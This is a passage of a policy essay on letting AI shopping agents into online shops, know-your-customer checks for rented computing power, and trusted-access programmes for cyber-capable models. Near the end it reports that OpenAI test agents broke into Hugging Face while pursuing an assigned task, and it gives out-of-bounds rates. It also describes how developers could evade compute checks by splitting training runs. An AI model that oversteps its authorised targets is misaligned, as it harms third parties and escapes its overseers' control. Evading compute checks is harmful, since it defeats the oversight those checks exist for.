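This victory is narrower than it sounds. The outcome might be different for an agent that contacts shops from its developer's own servers, and the court said Amazon could still enforce its terms of service as a private contract. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. hiQ won its appeal under the same hacking law but later lost over LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it.

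Amazon has taken the same route. On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, and on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If this dispute is about which computers contacted Amazon, it concerns the facts on which the August ruling rests. Perplexity is free of the injunction for now but still faces the lawsuit.

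### Must large platforms resist agents?

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal assistant, the evening before it filed the new complaint. It had asked Meta to remove Amazon from the product, and Meta had declined. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details, and bypassed the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Meta is one of the best-known companies in the world and, as Constantin notes, a business partner of Amazon's, so being well known doesn't get an agent admitted if the platform sees it as a threat.

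TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, and suggests advertising as a possible motive. Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising last year, around 10% of its revenue, and sponsored results don't help an agent find the cheapest pushchair. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Taken further, this argument implies that a large platform has no real choice but to block agents, because once people shop through an agent, the platform becomes one supplier among many, and the agent can switch to another without the customer noticing.

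This explains Amazon's behaviour fairly well, but "must" seems too strong. Amazon still makes a sale when an agent buys something, and about nine-tenths of its revenue comes from sources other than advertising (though advertising may account for a larger share of its profit). The argument also doesn't apply to small shops. A shop with few visitors and no advertising to sell may welcome an agent that compares prices, since that might be the only way new customers find it. If enough customers came to rely on agents, a platform that refused agents would lose those customers to competitors. Amazon presumably expects its customers to give up the agent rather than stop using Amazon.

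### Three principles for letting agents in

Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms and the security companies they hire have "practically unlimited discretion to block agent access". They wrote in July 2026, when the March injunction still suggested that the hacking law favoured platforms. The August ruling made that law less useful to platforms, but most of the claim still holds because nothing in the ruling obliges Amazon to serve Comet. A platform can still forbid bots in its terms of service and block them by technical means. US competition law does little to limit this discretion, since in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) the Supreme Court affirmed that companies generally have no duty to aid their rivals.

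They propose three principles to limit this discretion. The first is delegation, under which someone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent she has authorised. The second is transparency, under which platforms would have to disclose what they block and why, and agents would have to identify themselves and the person they act for. Where a person could visit anonymously, her agent would only have to show that somebody had authorised it. The third is proportional restriction, under which a platform may restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk. The restriction must serve that aim, be the mildest measure that can achieve it, and not do more harm than good.

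A requirement that agents identify themselves and a limit on platforms' reasons for refusing them are each needed for the other to work. If platforms may refuse identified agents for any reason, honest agents get blocked while disguised ones get through. Perplexity's refusal to name its assistant looks less bad given that Amazon had already said it wouldn't let the assistant in.

Pattison and colleagues say a platform may reasonably stop a customer from lending her access to a friend who would otherwise have had to pay, but that an AI agent gains nothing for itself. Even if the agent gains nothing, the company behind it can charge a subscription and learn what its users buy, which weakens the case for letting customers delegate their access to agents. Pattison and colleagues would count gathering training data on the side as a breach of the agent's authority, but a shop cannot easily see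 whether that is happening.

### Two shops with different reasons

Suppose a shop's records show that 3 in 100 orders from unidentified agents are made with stolen cards, compared with 1 in 1,000 orders from people (both numbers are invented). Pattison and colleagues consider preventing fraud a legitimate ground for refusing agents, and the shop's owner has evidence of fraud. Blocking all agents from every page would still go too far, because an agent that only reads prices can't commit card fraud. She could let agents browse and fill a basket, then ask the customer to confirm the payment. If the fraud continued, she could take orders only from agents that identify themselves. The engineers' agent would keep its access under either rule, because it reads public pages and buys nothing.

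A site owner may not have these milder options. A large retailer can build a separate check for payments, while a two-person shop may have only a single setting that allows or blocks all agents. A measure the owner cannot use is hardly an alternative, so what counts as proportionate for her depends partly on which settings Cloudflare and its competitors offer.

Suppose a shop charges more than its neighbours and bans agents so that customers won't find out. Pattison and colleagues list protecting a competitive position among the plausibly illegitimate grounds, so this ban fails whether or not milder measures are available. The owner will probably say instead that agents overload her server. Someone judging that claim would want to see her traffic logs and know why a cap on requests wouldn't be enough. Her claim would also be weaker if she let in agents that send her buyers and refused only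 those that compare prices. She would have a better case against a rival's crawler that downloads her whole catalogue every hour, since it isn't shopping for anyone.

Amazon has both kinds of reason for blocking Muse. The principles require agents to identify themselves, and evidence that Muse mishandles passwords would justify restricting it. The complaint about personalised pages is much weaker. Pattison and colleagues compare a user's agent to an ad blocker, which the law allows even though it costs sites money. Amazon's stronger reasons would justify its request that Meta remove the store from Muse altogether only if Meta refused to fix the problems with identification and passwords.

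US law doesn't currently impose this test on anyone. Pattison and colleagues think the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, could already act against a platform that promises open access but secretly blocks agents, because that may deceive customers. They also see some room to challenge blocking as unfair, but look to new legislation for firmer rules. Under the rule against deception alone, the owner of the second shop could comply by posting a notice that she doesn't serve agents.

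## Know-your-customer checks on computing power

Researchers and officials have proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) duty for companies that rent out chips. These companies would have to establish who their large customers are, and often what the computing is for. The reason is that they know these customers much better than a shop knows an AI agent that visits for a few seconds. They negotiate contracts with the customers, bill them and can switch off their machines.

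### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, urged the US government to require compute providers to check who their customers are. They worried that Chinese organisations could rent chips over the internet that US export controls stopped them from buying, and that the government had no reliable way of knowing who was training the most powerful models.

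The scheme would apply mainly to cloud companies with enough advanced chips to train a leading model, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Egan and Heim allow for adding companies that sell the hardware or train models on their own chips. Without that addition, a developer rich enough to build its own data centre would avoid the check.

Each provider would keep a running total of the computing that each customer had bought. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at a customer's data. Computing is usually measured in arithmetic operations, and the figure that recurs in US policy is 10²⁶ operations. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold at roughly the amount of computing behind GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which would have caught only a handful of models. Later that year, Heim and Egan (2023) backed 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's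 executive order on AI, in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the Commerce Department.

The provider would flag a customer at, say, 50% and again at 80% of the threshold, so that the check could finish before the customer reached it. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. The total includes trial runs, and Egan and Heim think it could be two to four times the computing used in the final run. A threshold of 10²⁶ might therefore catch a customer whose final run used only a quarter of that.

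The check would resemble opening a business bank account. The customer would provide its registration papers, a list of directors and details of its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it. For each of these people, the provider would want a date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It would compare the answers with government registries and ask what the computing is for and whether the customer will rent any of it to others. It would then watch for changes, such as usage that looks like training from a customer who said it would only run a finished model.

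The provider would report to the government only customers that fit a high-risk profile, which the government would define, so most customers would never be reported. Egan and Heim's possible warning signs include unclear funding, a request for far more computing power than leading models need, and strong ties to a country of concern. A director with a current post at a research institution in such a country could count as a tie. If the two engineers' company had grown large enough to reach the threshold, and one of them still taught part-time at a Chinese university, their provider might have to report them even though neither had done anything wrong.

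Egan and Heim set a narrower test for refusal. They wanted the United States to require providers to get a licence before selling above-threshold computing to anyone on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. A provider might also cut off a customer that wouldn't explain its funding, and the government could order a provider to stop serving a customer that broke the scheme's rules. The scheme is therefore an allowlist, but only above the threshold. Unverified customers can't buy computing at that level, while almost anybody who can prove who they are can.

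### What a provider can see

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe compute providers more broadly as intermediaries between AI developers and the state. They give providers four roles: securing AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. Egan and Heim's scheme draws mostly on record-keeping and enforcement, which extend what cloud companies already do.

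Verification is harder. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can establish how much computing a job used, and whether it was training a model or running one, from information the provider largely has already. Egan and Heim are a little more cautious. They concede that training and running can both need intensive computing, that a customer's stated purpose is difficult to check, and that some providers sell "confidential" computing designed so that even they can't see inside. They would start with the type of cluster and how its chips are connected. Even if this works well, the provider would learn the kind of job but not its purpose, because a model for finding security holes and a model for exploiting them could look the same to the provider.

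Heim and Egan find the cloud attractive mainly because a provider can stop the service at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. But the provider controls only the computing. A customer who has finished training and downloaded the model keeps it, so a check after the training run is mostly useful for the next one.

### US rules since 2021

The American effort began as a response to hacking. In January 2021, after Russian-linked intruders had broken into government networks partly through Microsoft's cloud services, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The work stalled when the industry objected. President Biden's October 2023 order revived it and extended it to cover AI training, and the department proposed a rule in January 2024.

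*Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes two duties in that proposal. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from foreign customers and identify their beneficial owners. They would also have had to report any foreign customer training a very large model, including the planned start and end dates, the expected amount of computing, and the customer's history of security breaches. The department could then use "special measures" to make a provider close or refuse an account. The same rules covered resellers, which buy cloud services in bulk and sell them on.

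Only the reporting duty depended on size. A foreign start-up renting a single chip would still have had to prove its identity. American customers would probably have faced some questions too, since a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking. The department never put the proposal into force. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, notes that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers.

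A second attempt came closer to a formal allowlist. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Companies could apply to become validated end users, which could import chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Companies from the United States and 18 close allies could seek universal status, which let them build data centres in most of the world if they kept no more than 7% of their computing power in any one country outside that group. Companies from most other countries could seek only national status, which capped the chips they could install in a given country at roughly 320,000 over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence, an exemption meant for buyers such as universities.

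The rule would have admitted companies based partly on their security and partly on their home country, so an equally careful Indian cloud company would have had less room to expand than an American one. It never took effect in practice. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

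The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or have a parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, and those already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence. Recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt.

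"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 of them. Operators must also add together data centres that share work over a network. The limit is much lower than 10²⁶, since 760 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and a decade to reach 10²⁶. The rule spares most small customers primarily because of their nationality and only secondarily because of their size.

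That departs from Heim and Egan's 2023 advice. They preferred refusing named organisations to restricting whole countries, partly because customers refused under a country-wide restriction might turn to less regulated providers or help China build its own industry. The bureau will decide licence applications case by case, so its policy could fall between these two approaches.

Congress has moved more slowly. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls on chips to remote use through the cloud, passed the House and was before the Senate in spring 2026. In June, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), two representatives introduced a milder bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Either bill will lapse if it hasn't passed both chambers when the new Congress convenes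 in January 2027.

### The Shenzhen University account

Shenzhen University is the usual example of what cloud providers miss. The university, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud while US export controls barred it from buying them. Neither Amazon nor the US government announced this, and Reuters journalists found it in Chinese procurement documents in 2024. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* presents the case as proof that cloud companies should be required to perform KYC checks.

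The purchase was probably legal. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. No export rule barred Amazon from selling to the university, so a better identity check alone would not have obliged it to refuse the sale.

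The purchase was also tiny. Reuters reported that the university paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, and bought the service through an intermediary. At $2 per chip-hour and the same chip speed as before, that buys about 2 × 10²² operations, or a five-thousandth of 10²⁶. Egan and Heim's scheme would not have triggered a check on the account. The 2024 proposal might have, since it required identity checks at every size and covered resellers, but only if the intermediary had told Amazon the truth about its client.

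The case supports light identity checks for everybody better than it supports thorough checks on the largest customers. It is weaker evidence of danger, because nobody trains a leading model for $28,000, though a thousand accounts of that size might matter. Heim and Egan suggested that the department collect totals from cloud companies every six months, showing how much computing power customers in each region had bought. These totals would show a sudden rise in small Chinese accounts without anyone having to vet a two-person start-up.

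### Where to put the threshold

The case for a high threshold assumes that dangerous models need a great deal of computing power. Anthropic weakened that assumption in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less" and notes that the figure includes the later stages of training. Outside estimates had generally been higher.

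According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computing, and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for rules on large AI developers. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

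The old threshold still has some use despite the disclosure. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions, and guesses that Anthropic's strongest models still took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. But he also illustrates how quickly a fixed number becomes outdated. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and new methods make training three times as efficient, the next developer can match it with 10²⁶. Egan and Heim anticipated this and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly.

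Lowering the threshold brings more customers and providers under the checks. The table shows how many, again assuming that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Total operations | Rental cost | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | A plausible customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | 32,000 | A leading AI developer |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 3,200 | A well-funded start-up |
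| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 320 | A university group with a large grant |
| 10²³ | $140,000 | 32 | A young company with its first investors |

The two engineers' $50,000 would buy less than a two-hundredth of 10²⁵ operations. Lowering the threshold to Anthropic's number would therefore exempt them and nearly all academic research. A company that can spend $14 million on chips can also handle the paperwork of identifying its directors. At this threshold, catching capable models and sparing newcomers conflict less than it might seem.

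The problem gets worse with time. Suppose that each year the same capability needs only a third as much computing. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²³ in four years, and a threshold lowered to match would cover the young company in the last row. If a government left the threshold unchanged, it would check the biggest customers thoroughly while others reached the same capability unobserved. backslashN fears that international agreements based on monitoring large clusters will face the same problem, and perhaps already do.

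Some crimes need little computing power. Egan and Heim acknowledge that specialised models which raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons can fall far below any practical computing threshold, and they leave these models to other safeguards. Their scheme also focuses on training. A gang that wanted to run an existing model would need far fewer chips, and if the model belonged to a developer, the only obstacle would be that developer's own checks on users.

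A threshold might combine computing power with another measure. California's SB 53, an AI safety law that Anthropic supported, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and also earn more than $500 million a year. Revenue is a sensible filter for deciding who must write safety reports, but a poor one for KYC, because a front company for a foreign army may have no revenue. Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A compute provider can't see a customer's loss, but it already tracks chip-hours for billing. This is a large part of why policymakers keep returning to computing power, even though it is widely considered a crude measure.

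### Fifty years of bank checks

Banks have run know-your-customer checks for decades, and the results are not encouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize and freeze much less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. That figure understates the benefit by some unknown amount, because it leaves out the criminals the checks deterred and the evidence banks supplied for other prosecutions. It is still very low for a system that cost American financial institutions about $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim take the spending figure from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and has some interest in a high number.

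The Bank Secrecy Act required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, but from 1972 to 1985 regulators didn't enforce this and few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive. Some split their money into sums below the threshold, which is called structuring, and others hid behind shell companies.

Small banks spend proportionally more on compliance. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks and found that the cost of complying with the act was about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. The sample is small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect when part of the cost is the same for every bank.

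These accounts leave out the harm that matters most to newcomers, which is being refused service. Banks sometimes drop a whole class of customers because checking each one isn't worth the trouble, a practice regulators call de-risking. The US Treasury's *De-Risking Strategy* (2023) found that this most often hurts small money-transfer firms, charities working in dangerous countries, and foreign banks that send little business, and that the main reason is profitability. A compute provider could easily do the same. Suppose it earns $5,000 a year from a start-up with a Chinese co-founder and estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance that the account will lead to a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $10,000, so the provider closes the account even though it doesn't suspect the start-up of anything.

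Developers could evade these checks in much the same way that customers evade checks at banks. A developer could split a training run into parts below the threshold and rent computing power for each part from a different provider, or hide its identity behind shell companies. Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to detect such evasion, possibly with a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers two providers have in common. They warn that competition law may restrict such sharing between competitors.

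In other respects, compute providers have an easier task than banks. Banks monitor an enormous number of payments, while only a few customers buy computing on the largest scale. Those customers usually book thousands of chips in advance through a sales team. They want the chips in one place with fast connections, so they lose more time and money by splitting the work than a bank customer does by splitting a cash deposit. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall either far below the threshold or well above it. But they were writing about GPT-4's level of computing, and there may be many more customers near 10²⁴.

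The analogy with banking is weakest on what counts as success. Stopping half of a gang's money halves what it can spend, but stopping half of the attempts to train a dangerous model may not prevent the harm, because one finished model can be copied without limit. A court can also freeze money years after a bank accepted it. However, there are so few very large training runs that stopping even one could matter more than any single bank report. The 0.2% figure is therefore a warning that determined people readily get around identity checks, but it doesn't predict how well such checks would work for cloud computing.

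### Small providers and the largest clouds

A KYC duty with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would hardly affect small compute providers. A training run of that size takes about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days, and a company that owns that many can afford a compliance department. Egan and Heim make this point in favour of their scheme. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover providers with a few thousand chips, and 10²⁴ would cover almost anyone who rents out AI chips as a business. At these lower thresholds, the duty becomes a fixed cost that Amazon can bear more easily than a provider with 20 employees.

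Checks could move customers towards large providers or towards less strict ones. An honest start-up in a hurry might choose a large cloud that already has its documents, and a small provider afraid of penalties might stop taking unusual customers. But a customer that values secrecy, for good or bad reasons, would look for a provider that checks less. Egan and Heim worry mostly about customers leaving for less strict providers, especially abroad, and want other countries to adopt matching rules. Nobody has measured either effect, because no general duty to check customers has yet applied. If only large providers had to check, small ones might gain some business, but also a disproportionate share of the customers that large ones had turned away.

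The 2024 proposal could have hurt resellers, because it would have made large cloud companies such as Amazon report what their resellers' customers were training. The simplest way for Amazon to limit that risk would be to work with fewer resellers and sell directly to their customers. Banks drop small money-transfer firms for the same reason, but Amazon would also gain the resellers' business.

The reports would be useful to a competitor. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure when Allison and Triolo wrote in 2024, and all three develop AI models. A foreign start-up renting from one of them would have had to tell that company when a training run would start, how large it would be and what kind of model it would produce. A rule could forbid the cloud division from passing this on, but the start-up could not easily check whether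 the division obeyed. Allison and Triolo cite a group of French experts who warned President Macron that the American plan endangered trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" of AI.

The November 2026 rule gives American companies a more direct advantage. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass them on. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. A Malaysian cloud company that wants to expand in Kuala Lumpur must therefore wait for a licence, while Microsoft can send the same chips to a data centre in the same city without one.

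## Trusted access run by AI developers

A compute provider knows how much computing a customer uses but usually can't tell what the customer is building. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see more because it can screen each request. It can also answer the same question differently for different customers. In trusted access programmes, developers use this control to reserve a model's riskiest capabilities for people they have vetted. The largest programmes concern cybersecurity, where finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

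### Staged releases and paid plans

Trusted access resembles two older practices, staged releases and paid enterprise plans, but neither waiting nor paying is enough to get it. In a staged release, a few users get a new model first and everyone else gets it later, while an enterprise plan is open to any customer who pays. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says that a purchase alone does not guarantee access to its specialised model. Payment may still be necessary, since Anthropic's programme excludes people on its free plan.

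Developers often combine these practices. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with its cyber skills limited to defensive uses, and planned to open the advanced functions gradually to vetted defenders, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first that month. This is closer to a staged release in which an allowlist determines who gets access first.

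### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had no plans to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners. They were the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon (through its cloud business), the chip and network equipment makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, Carvão (2026) called this restricted release a departure from how companies had released proprietary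 frontier models.

Participants could scan their own software and open-source code, and test systems by simulating attacks. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if split equally among 50 organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. A scan that read 10 million tokens and wrote one million would cost $375, so a small security firm would have found it harder to get access than to pay for it. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it sets the price, and they introduce future customers to the product. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

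In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partner organisations. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect over 100 million people. Applicants therefore had to be important as well as trustworthy, and the two engineers could have fully convinced Anthropic that they were trustworthy and still fallen far short on importance.

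In August Anthropic began offering some of the model's results to people who couldn't use the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer a model directly. A customer who receives only a suggested repair can't ask for an attack. Anthropic therefore let its scanning product, Claude Security, run on the newer Mythos 5, and said it was working with partners to build the model into their products. It also set up a $35 million fund, again in credits, for groups that secure open-source software.

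On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given a wider group of vetted users looser safeguards on less powerful models. *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지* (정, 2026) reports that Glasswing members moved to the top tier without a new procedure, while new applicants for that tier face a joint review with the US government. It also reports Anthropic's count of more than 129,000 flaws found through Glasswing from April to July, including 33,000 high-risk ones. Two days after the merger, Anthropic (2026) conceded that these efforts had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

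### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began with individual users. It launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Applicants sent a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI, says he missed the launch and found the April announcement of the next stage hard to follow.

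A week after Glasswing, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refused fewer security requests, and said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. According to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026), individuals could verify themselves on a web page, while company teams applied through an OpenAI account representative. A young firm might not have such a representative.

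Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating organisations, mostly large banks and technology companies. Five of them (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks) were also launch partners in Glasswing. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits, and the first recipients were smaller specialists: Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits.

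OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with more precise safeguards, so it refused legitimate work less often. A smaller group could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive rather than more skilled.

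Anyone who took over a verified account would gain the access that vetting was meant to restrict, so OpenAI also tightened account security. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security. Organisations could instead attest that their staff used a login method resistant to phishing (fake websites or messages that trick people into giving up their passwords). From September, all individual accounts in the programme needed a physical security key.

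OpenAI has since put its cyber models, code-scanning tools and business partners under one brand, Daybreak. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Tools with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (Morano, 2026) gives the launch date as 12 May. Trusted Access became the rules for who gets access. Since August, OpenAI has offered two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers the specialised cyber models.

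### One request at three levels

OpenAI's May announcement gives an example of how the access levels differ. A user names a published flaw in a common tool for building websites and asks for working code that exploits it. A defender might want this code to check that a fix has worked. The default model either stops the chat with a warning or declines and suggests something safer, such as a program that detects vulnerable versions. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

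The user then asks to run the exploit against a live website. The Trusted Access version declines and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and reports that it worked on a test service. Nothing in the sample request proves that the user has permission to test the site, so the safety of GPT-5.5-Cyber's answer depends on the vetting beforehand, the limits on approved use and the monitoring afterwards.

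These refusals come both from separate filters that screen requests and from the model itself, which has learned to decline some of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the filters, while Red adds a model trained to decline less. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%.

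For offensive work, nearly all of the difference was between Blue and Red. The gap was much smaller for the kind of work the two engineers do. When OpenAI tested the models on finding flaws in a code base and reporting them well, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

Vetting the user also doesn't control what the model does. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI trained its next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to act only on targets a researcher has authorised. Riley reports a test in which the model gets a difficult task surrounded by easy targets that it must leave alone. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

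### Institutions or individuals

Glasswing and the first version of Trusted Access used different criteria for admission. For Glasswing, Anthropic started with the organisations whose software mattered most. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, the repair protects every hospital and shop that installs it. A developer can also watch 50 organisations more closely than thousands of people, and each organisation has a contract and a reputation to lose. But admitting a bank means trusting employees whom the developer has never checked.

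OpenAI started with verified people, which let in independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. A passport is much harder to replace than the 26-cent accounts in the Cambridge study, so a ban is more likely to last. However, the gang could apply through a member with a genuine passport and no criminal record. OpenAI also weighs an applicant's intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last measures usefulness rather than honesty, and a large security company will usually score higher on it than two strangers.

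The two approaches soon became more similar. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its rules on 30 April, and that TechCrunch pointed out OpenAI had earlier mocked Anthropic for restricting Mythos. By autumn, Anthropic was taking applications from individuals for its lowest tier, while OpenAI was offering its most capable cyber model only to selected customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributed that limit to fears that malicious users could use the model to make attacks much more powerful.

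### Admission rules in late 2026

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out its current rules in unusual detail. The table compares them with what OpenAI announced in August and November.

| Level | Who can apply | Work covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; decision in about two days |
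| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Proof of experience, staff background checks, at most 75 users; two weeks or longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on systems such as power grids | Review with the US government, at most 25 users; no target time |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Most defensive work | Identity check; security key for individual accounts |
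| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced flaw research, break-in tests | Further approval |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers at first | Authorised flaw research | Requests from approved networks by default |

OpenAI planned to extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers within weeks of its November launch. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) lists the price as $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, slightly below Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview.

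Each of the two engineers could apply for Defense Access with a passport and perhaps a live selfie. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. The engineers' company could also apply, with its registration number and a statement that it properly protects its accounts. If the engineers found a flaw in a shop's checkout software on their own initiative and reported it to the maker, Anthropic would count that as internal use, which every tier covers.

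The engineers would need a separate approval to work for paying shops. They would have to run the model themselves and send each shop only results they had reviewed. They could also apply to sell a defensive product whose users never see the model's raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let customers prompt the model, whoever makes them.

The two engineers would find Red Team Access harder to get. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply recent evidence such as a client reference. Both engineers would therefore need a certificate, and they couldn't qualify this way in their first year.

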